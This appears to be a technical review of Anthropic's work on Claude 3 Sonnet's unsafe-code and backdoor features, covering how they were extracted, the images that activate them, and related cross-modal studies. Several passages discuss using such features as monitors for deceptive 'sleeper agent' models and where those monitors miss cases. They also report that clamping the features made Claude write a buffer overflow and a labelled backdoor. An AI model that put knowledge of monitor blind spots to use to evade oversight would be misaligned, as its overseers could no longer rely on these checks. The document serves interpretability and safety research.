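# Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe-code and backdoor features and the images that activate them

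## What Anthropic found and how the features were extracted

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, in March 2024. That May, a team at the company published a study in which they broke the model's internal numbers down into millions of components, called features. Many of these tracked a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the chemist Rosalind Franklin or a bug in a piece of code. One feature tracked security vulnerabilities in software, and another tracked backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program that bypass its normal protections. Both features also responded to images.

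*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three features connected with unsafe code. The backdoor feature, which responds to text discussing backdoors, also fired (took a value above zero) on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a USB drive hidden inside, and advertisements for keyloggers, which are programs or devices that secretly record what someone types. The unsafe-code feature, which responds to security vulnerabilities, also fired on images of people bypassing security measures. The code-error feature responds to bugs and exceptions, and the paper reports no image result for it.

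Images that activate the backdoor feature show something concealed, such as a disguised camera, but those that activate the unsafe-code feature need not. A picture of someone getting past a locked gate in plain view resembles vulnerable code because in both a protection fails. The two features also come from separate training runs. The unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, is from a set of about one million features, and the backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, is from a set of about 34 million. When the researchers forced the features to high values, the unsafe-code and backdoor features led Claude to write insecure code, and the code-error feature led it to report an error in code that had none.

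### Activations and superposition

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Claude and most other language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through the residual stream. This stream holds one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Halfway through the model, a token's vector holds the accumulated output of every earlier layer.

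Nobody can read such a vector directly because, as Anthropic explained in its announcement of the work, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, describes a neuron in a tiny, single-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

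The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so a signal along one barely registers along the other. These small overlaps add up when many concepts are present at once, so the scheme works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that any given token involves very few of them.

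Sparsity also makes it possible to undo the mixing. If nearly all of the concept strengths are zero, the few that are not can often be recovered, even though there are millions of strengths and only a few thousand numbers to recover them from. Doing this exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Bricken and colleagues used an approximate method, the sparse autoencoder. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

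### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the language model, whose only job is to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set is the dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

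Here **x** is the residual-stream vector, and feature *i* has its own list of weights and its own bias. The encoder multiplies the vector by the weights, adds the bias and applies ReLU, which turns any negative result into zero. A negative bias works as a threshold. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

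*F* is the size of the dictionary, each **d** is the direction belonging to one feature, and **c** is a fixed offset, the same for every input. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

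The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every feature in use, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The second term includes the length of the decoder direction because training could otherwise halve every feature's strength, double the length of its direction, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the month before, Anthropic's team called including this length the most important change to its method since the one-layer study.

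In a simplified case, a vector contains an amount *s* of a single feature whose direction has length one. With the sparsity penalty λ*f*, the loss is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2. Whenever *s* is below λ/2, the best choice is to leave the feature at zero, so the penalty produces sparsity. It also makes any feature that does fire too weak by λ/2. Templeton and colleagues, who set λ at 5, list this "shrinkage" among the limitations of their method and believe it did significant harm. Anthropic has since changed the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a version that replaces plain ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a hard threshold for each feature, and uses a penalty that levels off for strong features instead of continuing to grow.

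The autoencoder is trained without labels, and its loss has no term for security, cameras or any other concept. People, or a language model helping them, name a feature afterwards by looking at what activates it.

### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, working with the finetuned model that customers used at the time. The residual stream is smaller than the layers that feed it, so training takes less compute. It also combines contributions that the model may have spread across several earlier layers. The researchers chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there, away from both the raw input and the choice of the next word.

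They trained three autoencoders on the same layer:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary therefore has a good deal fewer working features than the number in its name. Training evidently worked less well at that scale than in the smaller experiments Anthropic had described in April, where fewer than 1% of features died. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is under one in 100,000 for the largest.

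The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The paper gives no matching figure for images. The dictionaries also lacked features for some concepts the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared more often in the data were much more likely to have their own feature.

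Most of the features tested were not simply copies of individual neurons. The team compared a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

To find a particular feature among millions, the researchers mostly gave the model one or a few prompts about a subject and looked at which features activated most strongly, using machine-written labels as a guide. For the unsafe-code feature, they assembled a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, fitted a simple classifier to the feature activations, and searched for features that distinguished the two. They therefore selected the feature for its response to code, without considering its response to images.

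### What "text-only training" refers to

Anthropic built Claude 3 Sonnet to handle images as well as text. Its *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the document that accompanied the release, presents image input as a key enhancement of the whole family. Users can upload photographs, tables and graphs, and the model answers in text. The abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the features as "generalizing to images despite text-only training", but this does not mean that Claude 3 Sonnet itself learned from text alone.

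Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on activations recorded while the model processed text resembling its own training data. That data included no images. It also included no conversations in a chatbot's question-and-answer format, so even ordinary use of Claude differed somewhat from what the autoencoder was trained on. The directions that the autoencoder learned from text still gave sensible results when the model processed images.

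How that is possible becomes clearer from the encoder formula, which has no input for modality. The encoder receives a vector and nothing else, with no marker for whether words or pixels gave rise to it. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers in place of thousands, and suppose one feature has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −1. The values below are invented:

| What the model is processing | Activation | Weighted sum plus bias | Feature strength |
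|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a backdoor | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Image of a hidden camera | (1, 1.5) | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Something unrelated | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.4 + 0.12 − 1 = −0.48 | 0 |

The feature fires on both the image and the text because each produces an activation that points far enough along (0.8, 0.6) to clear the threshold. The autoencoder needs no information about cameras, because Claude does all the processing that maps pixels to that region of the space.

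However, if the model had represented pictured cameras along a separate direction, for instance at (−0.9, 1.2), the weighted sum would have been −0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = −1, and the feature would have stayed inactive. The image result therefore reflects something about Claude 3 Sonnet itself, which is that its activations for certain pictures and certain passages of text overlap along these directions.

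The same arithmetic can also produce false alarms. A picture of a garden at (1.5, 0.5) would score 1.2 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.5. Training set the thresholds to suit text, and pictures may shift activations in ways that text never does. This is a practical concern because Templeton and colleagues found a group of features that fired strongly on many images regardless of their content. A feature that fires on an image of a hidden camera is therefore much more informative if it doesn't also fire on an image of a garden.

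### Two kinds of generalization

Templeton and colleagues cite the image result as one of two reasons for optimism about safety. They hope interpretability could serve as a check on models that behave well in training but might behave badly once deployed. Such a check has to keep working on inputs unlike those used to build it (called "off-distribution" inputs).

The authors call image activations "in some sense *dramatically* off-distribution" for the autoencoder, whose training data contained no images. The qualifier "in some sense" matters because the vectors it received still came from the same layer of the same model, which had already converted the pictures into its own internal representations. How much those vectors differed from the training vectors is an empirical question that the absence of images from the dataset does not settle.

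The features also generalize between abstract and concrete examples. The security vulnerability feature fires both on general discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. Anthropic's researchers therefore hope that if the autoencoder's training text includes abstract discussion of a danger, the resulting feature might catch specific instances of it. That would be very useful for detecting treacherous AI systems, which are widely discussed but have few real examples.

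The evidence for this hope is weaker than the evidence that features generalize from text to images. The autoencoder was not trained on images, but its training text was a broad mixture much like the model's own training data, which almost certainly included vulnerable code and discussion of it. A feature that fires on both may have learned from both. The authors call both observations very preliminary. A direct test would remove the vulnerable code from the autoencoder's training text, keep the discussion, and check whether a feature learned from the discussion alone still fired on the code.

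## What the example images and steering experiments show

Researchers can learn about a feature by observing which inputs activate it, or by setting it to a chosen strength and reading what the model writes. Anthropic's team did both with the two security features for text but reported only observations for images, so the image findings depend heavily on which pictures they looked at.

### How the researchers chose the features and images

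Templeton and colleagues found the unsafe-code feature using code examples adapted from an earlier study of "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. They used a linear classifier, which multiplied each feature's strength by a learned weight and added up the results to predict whether the code was vulnerable. A feature with a large weight helps to distinguish vulnerable code from other code. The paper describes this procedure only for the unsafe-code feature. In other searches, the researchers often wrote several prompts about a concept, kept the features that fired on all of them, and discarded any that also fired on "negative" prompts about something else.

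Negative prompts mattered most for images, where they helped screen out features that fire on almost any picture. In one search, the researchers gave Claude a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining features were one for the bridge, two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The filter is useful for finding features, but it removes only those that fire on the negative picture, so a feature that is inactive on the picture of Swift could still fire on ordinary wall clocks. The researchers don't name any negative images for either security feature.

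The researchers took the example texts from The Pile and Common Crawl, two large research datasets, and included random samples at each level of activation as well as the strongest examples. They picked the images by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, a free media library, and say in their appendix that the images were not a random sample.

The paper does not give the size of the image collection or say whether anyone added pictures with a particular feature in mind. Hidden cameras ranking first among 50,000 varied photographs would be strong evidence, but if someone had collected a few dozen pictures of spy gadgets because they expected the backdoor feature to respond, the result would show only that it can. In an interview included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, recalls being "kind of delighted" that devices with hidden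 cameras came up as the top image examples. His account fits a search through the images better than a prediction about which ones would activate the feature.

### Specificity and false alarms

The paper's most systematic check of what features respond to concerns specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, to score passages of text against this scale:

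| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature's description has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The description fits the passage only vaguely, or fits a part far from where the feature fired |
| 2 | The description fits the activating words loosely, or fits the text near them |
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the activating words |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers chose these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and they warn that the four are not representative. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, but weak ones matched much less well. For example, some of the transit feature's weakest activations came from instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

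Weak activations are also far more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post from soon after the paper's release, points out that by the paper's own scale, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Its author estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. Templeton and colleagues are less worried about weak activations because the strongest ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand the model's output, but less helpful if the feature is used as an alarm, because someone has to choose the threshold that triggers it.

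The researchers published no such scores for the unsafe-code feature, the backdoor feature or any image. For the four simpler features, they showed sample pictures that produced low and high activations, but Opus scored only text. They also ran the test, again on text, for randomly chosen features, which proved more specific than neurons. They explain that abstract features are harder to assess quantitatively, which is surely true of a concept like bypassing security. But without scores for images, nobody can say how often the backdoor feature activates on pictures unrelated to backdoors.

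Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 images in a collection of 1,000,000 show hidden devices, and that the feature fires on 90% of those and on 0.5% of the rest. It would produce 900 hits and 4,995 false alarms. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct, because innocent pictures are so much more numerous. A researcher who looked at the 20 strongest examples would see about 0.3% of the alarms, and all 20 might show hidden cameras.

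Raising the threshold would remove many of the false alarms and some of the hits. The second row below assumes, again purely for illustration, that a stricter threshold catches 60% of the hidden devices and 0.01% of the other pictures:

| Threshold | Hidden devices caught | Hidden devices missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15% |
| High | 600 | 400 | about 100 | 86% |

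The forum post makes the same objection to using the code-error feature as a shutdown trigger. A low threshold would produce too many false positives, and a high one would miss some errors.

### Sensitivity

A monitor also needs sensitivity, meaning that the feature reliably fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of inputs about the concept, which is difficult to generate. A feature may also track something narrower than its label suggests and so miss inputs that match the label. They expected this problem to grow as features became more abstract. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each one. They report no corresponding check for the security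 features.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. They used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features scored well. However, of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. In a blinded test, people judged 79% of a sample of new passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

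A feature can have a clear meaning and convincing examples and still miss many cases. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. That is some reason for caution about the backdoor feature, which comes from Anthropic's largest dictionary, but an average from other models is weak evidence about any single feature. Nobody has published a sensitivity figure for the backdoor feature on images, so it may respond to only a few kinds of spy camera.

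### Other explanations for the image result

The pictures may contain the relevant words. An advertisement for a keylogger usually names the product and explains its purpose. Olah describes one of the unsafe-code images as people clicking past a Chrome warning that a site's security certificate might be wrong, and such a warning is mostly text. The hidden-camera images may also include text, because a well-disguised camera looks like an ordinary object and a photograph needs some sign of what it is, perhaps a visible lens or a caption. Claude 3 Sonnet can read text in images, and researchers had earlier found neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that respond to written words as well as to pictures.

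If the words in the pictures activate the feature, it is still useful to know that the dictionary transfers from text to images. But Claude would then only need to read the words, and the feature need not represent any similarity between a camera in a clock and a backdoor in a program. Covering the words in each picture would be a simple way to test this, but the paper does not report doing so.

The backdoor feature might also represent something broader than backdoors. Its listed description is "Discussion of backdoors in code", and Claude wrote most of the descriptions in that list. Covert surveillance would explain the cameras, audio recorders and keyloggers. It fits jewellery with a USB drive inside less well, since a USB drive stores files and need not spy on anyone. Disguise, in the sense of a harmless-looking object with a concealed function, would cover all four. The published pictures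 cannot separate these possibilities, but different pictures could. This table sets out what each account would predict for images without any writing:

| Test image | Concealed way in | Covert surveillance | Disguise | Legible words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera inside a clock | Fires, by analogy | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Spare key under a doormat | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Neighbour watching through binoculars | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
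| Hollow book with a flask inside | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |

Pictures of hidden cameras might also activate other features in the 1M dictionary. Templeton and colleagues list features for spying on someone without their knowledge (1M/858124), obtaining information through surreptitious observation (1M/154372), secrecy or discreetness (1M/268551), and things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath (1M/705666). Any of these might suit a hidden camera better than a feature for backdoors in code, but the researchers do not compare them with the backdoor feature on the example images. The analogy with software would be much more convincing if the backdoor feature stood out. If the spying feature fired much more strongly, the backdoor feature would look like one of several loosely related responses.

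A fair comparison would have to account for the backdoor feature belonging to the 34M dictionary. Using the paper's list of safety-relevant features, the forum post identifies counterparts in the 34M dictionary for only 7 of the 22 from the 1M dictionary. The features for spying and surreptitious observation are among those without one. As a commenter on the post objected, the list is not exhaustive, so unlisted counterparts may well exist. But if the 34M dictionary has no feature for spying, the backdoor feature might fire on spy cameras because it is the closest direction available. Researchers could check this by passing the same image activations through both autoencoders.

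Selection could make the match between the features and the pictures look cleaner than it is. The researchers had millions of features and an unknown number of pictures to choose from, and they wrote about the cases that interested them. They could easily have left out irrelevant pictures that activated the features and relevant pictures that did not. Still, coincidence alone is unlikely to explain why a backdoor feature activated on hidden cameras, recorders and keylogger advertisements. The average live feature in the 34M dictionary fires on fewer than one token of text in 40,000, so a chance match of this kind is unlikely even allowing for the many tokens in a picture. The researchers also did not choose the unsafe-code feature for its pictures.

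### What steering adds

Activation examples alone cannot show that a feature does anything. As Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function. They therefore used steering, also called clamping, to test whether the features influence what Claude writes.

The procedure splits the residual-stream vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves out. The researchers set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value *v*, add the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. Everything apart from the chosen feature cancels, so the new vector is:

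$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(v - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping moves the vector along a single direction. The researchers clamp the feature at every token and express *v* as a multiple of the highest value they observed for that feature on the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum were 8, clamping an inactive feature to five times its maximum would add 40 units along its direction at each token.

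With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude completed a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text has 13 characters, but C adds an invisible character to mark the end, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Claude reserved only 13, so the last byte lands outside the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, a well-known type of security vulnerability. The program also never released the memory. Without steering, Claude reserved 14 bytes and released them afterwards.

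The steered program is good evidence that the direction affects Claude's coding, because it contains a realistic mistake and not just talk about security. Whether the direction is specifically about security is less clear. Forgetting to release memory is usually just sloppy, and a feature for careless programming might have produced both faults.

Clamping the backdoor feature made Claude write a program containing a backdoor, with helpful comments and a variable name that included the word "backdoor". This closely matches the feature's label, but it fits less well with the idea that the feature represents disguise, since code meant to hide a backdoor would be unlikely to label it. Any model pushed hard towards the idea of backdoors might write a labelled one, so the result doesn't show that Claude uses the feature to recognise concealed backdoors in someone else's code.

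The researchers named both features from the text that activated them, then saw matching behaviour when they steered Claude on prompts where the features would normally be inactive. This makes it much less likely that the labels fit only by coincidence. Steering with other features changed Claude's output in ways specific to each feature, which is evidence against the possibility that strong steering with any feature produces insecure code. But the researchers published only one example of steered output for each security feature. They tested the code-error feature more fully by also lowering it to minus five times its maximum, and Claude then ignored a real error. The paper gives no example of lowering either security feature.

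Steering strength also matters. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature above its maximum observed value before the output changed in interesting ways. They suspect this is because several related features normally fire together, whereas steering changes only one. Clamping a feature to around 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. An effect at five times the maximum shows what the feature can do when amplified, but its effect at ordinary strength might be small.

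A later study tested steering on the same model more systematically. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and ran two bias evaluations and two capability evaluations for each. The company called the results mixed and found that steering worked within a limited "sweet spot" of strengths. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises the outcome as fewer instances of bias but worse performance. No one has published a test of the two security features on that scale.

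Later work on other models also shows why steering results are hard to predict from activation examples. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features from two Gemma 2 models on how closely they matched patterns in the input and how strongly they promoted the expected words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers mostly tracked the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and those in the middle scored low on both. Anthropic's dictionaries also come from a middle layer. The scores rely on matching individual words, so they may undervalue abstract features, but they suggest that researchers should separately test what a feature detects and what it causes.

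The paper reports no experiment in which the researchers showed Claude a picture of a hidden camera and then raised, lowered or removed the backdoor feature, so it does not establish whether the feature affects what Claude says about such images. In two worked examples on text, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured the change in Claude's next word. How strongly a feature fired correlated only weakly with the effect of removing it (about 0.12). The backdoor feature could therefore fire strongly on a disguised camera while contributing almost nothing to Claude's description of it.

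*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports a later experiment of roughly this kind on a self-driving model. The researchers edited road scenes by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how much each feature changed. They then increased the same features directly and measured the effect on braking. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the two measurements tended to agree. The corresponding test for Claude would be to replace the clock containing a camera in the picture with an ordinary clock, record how the backdoor feature changed, and then suppress the feature on the original picture to see whether Claude still mentioned the camera.

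## Tests of cross-modal features in other models

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment. It requires the model's internal activations and a dictionary trained on them, and Anthropic does not appear to have released the model's weights or the dictionaries. Anthropic also retired Claude 3 Sonnet from its own platform on 21 July 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to retired models fail. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make those models available again. Its own researchers could presumably rerun the experiment if they kept the dictionaries.

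Outsiders can look for similar features in open models, whose weights anyone can download. The studies described below test the more general idea behind the Sonnet result, that a model represents a concept along the same direction whether it appears in an image or in text. None of them tested a feature for backdoors or software vulnerabilities on images.

### Earlier multimodal neurons

In 2005, neuroscientists led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga reported cross-modal responses in single human neurons, which they recorded in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported similar neurons in the company's CLIP model. One responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. This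 sensitivity to writing also made CLIP easy to fool. It classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

These CLIP neurons are in a vision network, which receives words only as images of text. CLIP is also trained directly to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Language models that accept images are usually trained only to produce the right text, so if they represent pictures and words along the same directions, their training did not directly require it.

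### Faces drawn in text

Anthropic returned to the subject in October 2025 with newer models. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied pictures made entirely of text. Some were ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and others were SVG files, which list a picture's shapes with their positions, sizes and colours.

The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in both formats, removed any comments that might identify the face or its parts, and recorded Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature activations. One feature fired on the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. Neither drawing contained the word "eye", so the feature cannot have been responding to a label. That explanation remains possible for the photographs in the Sonnet study.

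The feature also depended on context. An @ sign did not activate it alone, but did when it followed the lines that form the top of a head. In the SVG version, a circle for the face was enough context. The activation disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, because a language model reads from beginning to end and nothing before the eyes indicated that the shapes belonged to a face.

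The researchers tested the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a drawing of a dog, drawn in code. A feature for mouths and lips fired most strongly on the curve that formed the dog's mouth. After the researchers moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes in the code, the feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle near the eyes that looks rather like a mouth. The feature therefore seems to track how the model interprets a shape, even when that interpretation is wrong.

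For the steering test, the researchers gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face and asked for a drawing in a similar style. They chose which features to steer by looking at activations on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. Setting a "say smile" feature to negative values turned the smile into a frown, and intermediate strengths gave a straight mouth. Raising a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Features that promote a word in the output worked better than features that respond to a concept in the input, which fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between detecting a concept and causing the model to output it.

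Every input in Tarng and colleagues' study was text, and the autoencoders' training text may well have included SVG code and ASCII art, so the study doesn't reproduce the generalization from text to images seen in Claude 3 Sonnet. Tarng and colleagues say they focused mainly on concrete entities, and they leave open whether similar features exist for more abstract qualities such as artistic style. They present the work as preliminary and give examples rather than rates.

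### Text-trained dictionaries on image tokens

The closest direct test applied text-trained autoencoders to real photographs. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a small vision-language model by connecting CLIP's vision encoder to the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B, the model that Tian and colleagues studied. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A linear adapter (a single matrix multiplication) converted each vector into an image token that Gemma could process alongside words.

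The researchers kept the weights of CLIP and Gemma fixed and trained only the adapter, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. Gemma therefore learned nothing from images, and the autoencoders Google had already trained on its text activations still matched the model exactly. If those autoencoders also worked on the image tokens, the adapter must have translated images into something close to Gemma's existing language features.

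At each layer, the researchers first measured how well the autoencoder reconstructed the image tokens, using the same squared error as in its training. An autoencoder might achieve a low error on an unfamiliar vector by combining hundreds of unrelated features, so they also measured what fraction of the dictionary was active on each token. Finally, they discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images, which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's negative images. From the remaining features, they took the three that fired most strongly on each image and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

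All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image tokens were hard to reconstruct and activated too many features, and the descriptions matched the pictures less often. The researchers used 5,000 examples for the first two measures and 1,000 for the third. They plotted the match rates but did not state the numbers. They also do not describe checking how often GPT-4o would accept features from a different picture, though a description such as "people" would fit many photographs by chance.

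Layer 18 is about 70% of the way through Gemma, whereas Anthropic's dictionaries came from the middle layer of Sonnet. There is no strong reason to expect good alignment between images and text to appear at the same depth in both models, because Anthropic built Sonnet to handle images, while Gemma received image information only through an adapter. If Sonnet did work like this small model, its middle layer would be too early for good alignment.

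The pattern does not hold for every language model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements with three vision encoders and three language models. Image tokens again aligned late in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, they never aligned, and at every layer they were hard to reconstruct and the match rate was low. A model can evidently answer questions about pictures even when its text dictionary captures its representations of them poorly.

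Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter to align image tokens with text tokens by adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error on image tokens to the training loss. This penalised the adapter for producing vectors that the text dictionary could not reconstruct. After this change, image tokens resembled text tokens from the first layer onward in all three language models. In one configuration, at least one of the top three features matched the picture 63% of the time. The rate was 58% for sketches, paintings and other images unlike the training photographs.

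To test whether the directions had any effect, the researchers selected the patches containing an object, such as a cat, and either subtracted the text feature for "cat" or added the one for "dog". They then asked the model to describe the picture. A judge model gave 2 points if the edit worked without introducing invented details, 1 point if it worked but did introduce them, and 0 if it failed. These are the average scores over 100 photographs for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without captions:

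| Edit | Ordinary adapter | Adapter trained to align |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | 0.22 | 1.43 |
| Replace the object | 0.06 | 1.46 |

Directions learned from text can therefore control what a model reports seeing, provided that training has aligned the image tokens with text. The ordinary adapter's poor scores are less informative than they look, because Kravets and colleagues edited the first three layers of Gemma, well before image tokens align on their own.

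Both studies kept the language model fixed. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA-NeXT, an open model whose language component was trained further as it learned to handle images, which is probably closer to Sonnet's situation. They added a vector to the image tokens to try to make the model describe one kind of object as another. Vectors calculated from pictures worked well. For example, pushing a picture of hay bales towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. Vectors calculated from the corresponding words did no better than random ones.

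A second experiment suggests a reason. When the researchers set all the image tokens to zero at an early layer, the model's descriptions became incoherent, but doing so after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. By then, the model had apparently copied the necessary information from the image tokens to the text tokens. Human raters found that features with matching meanings in text and images became more common in later layers. In this model, image tokens therefore most resemble language in the later layers, after the model has largely stopped using them.

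If Sonnet resembles LLaVA-NeXT, the backdoor feature could fire on the tokens of a hidden-camera image after the model has already extracted the information it needs. But Rajaram and colleagues did not steer with features from a text-trained dictionary, so their negative result applies only to the two simpler kinds of word vector they tried.

### One concept, two directions

A feature can fire on both pictures and words even if the two don't share exactly the same direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured the angle between the picture and word directions in CLIP and three similar models. These models represent a whole image or a whole caption as a single vector, called a joint embedding, in a space common to both. Anthropic's measurements, and those in the previous section's studies, came instead from the residual stream of a language model.

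The researchers trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors. They then paired features by how strongly they fired together on images and their own captions, and calculated the cosine distance between the two directions in each pair:

$$d = 1-\cos(\boldsymbol{\phi},\boldsymbol{\psi})$$

Here **φ** is the image direction and **ψ** is the text direction. A distance of 0 means the directions are identical, and 1 means they are perpendicular. An image feature and a text feature that both responded to baseball were 0.42 apart, an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for police officers was 0.50 apart, or 60 degrees. Distances were generally not close to 0, even for the pairs that activated together most reliably.

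Those angles are large, but random directions would be nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.58 for baseball indicates substantial overlap. Suppose a text feature fires when the strength along its direction exceeds 2. Text about baseball at strength 3 would activate it. A picture of baseball at the same strength would contribute only 3 × 0.58 = 1.74, which would not. At strength 5, the picture would contribute 2.9 and the feature would fire, though more weakly than it would for text. If Sonnet's residual stream has a similar geometry, its text-trained features would respond to clear pictures of a concept but not to fainter ones.

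The same geometry affects autoencoders trained on both images and text. If a single direction has to represent a concept in both, the best choice lies halfway between the image and text directions and loses a fraction (1 − cos θ)/2 of the squared strength, where θ is the angle between them. For baseball, the loss is 21%. An autoencoder with enough capacity can avoid it by learning separate features for pictured and written baseball, and Lee and colleagues prove that minimising reconstruction error favours this solution when features are very sparse.

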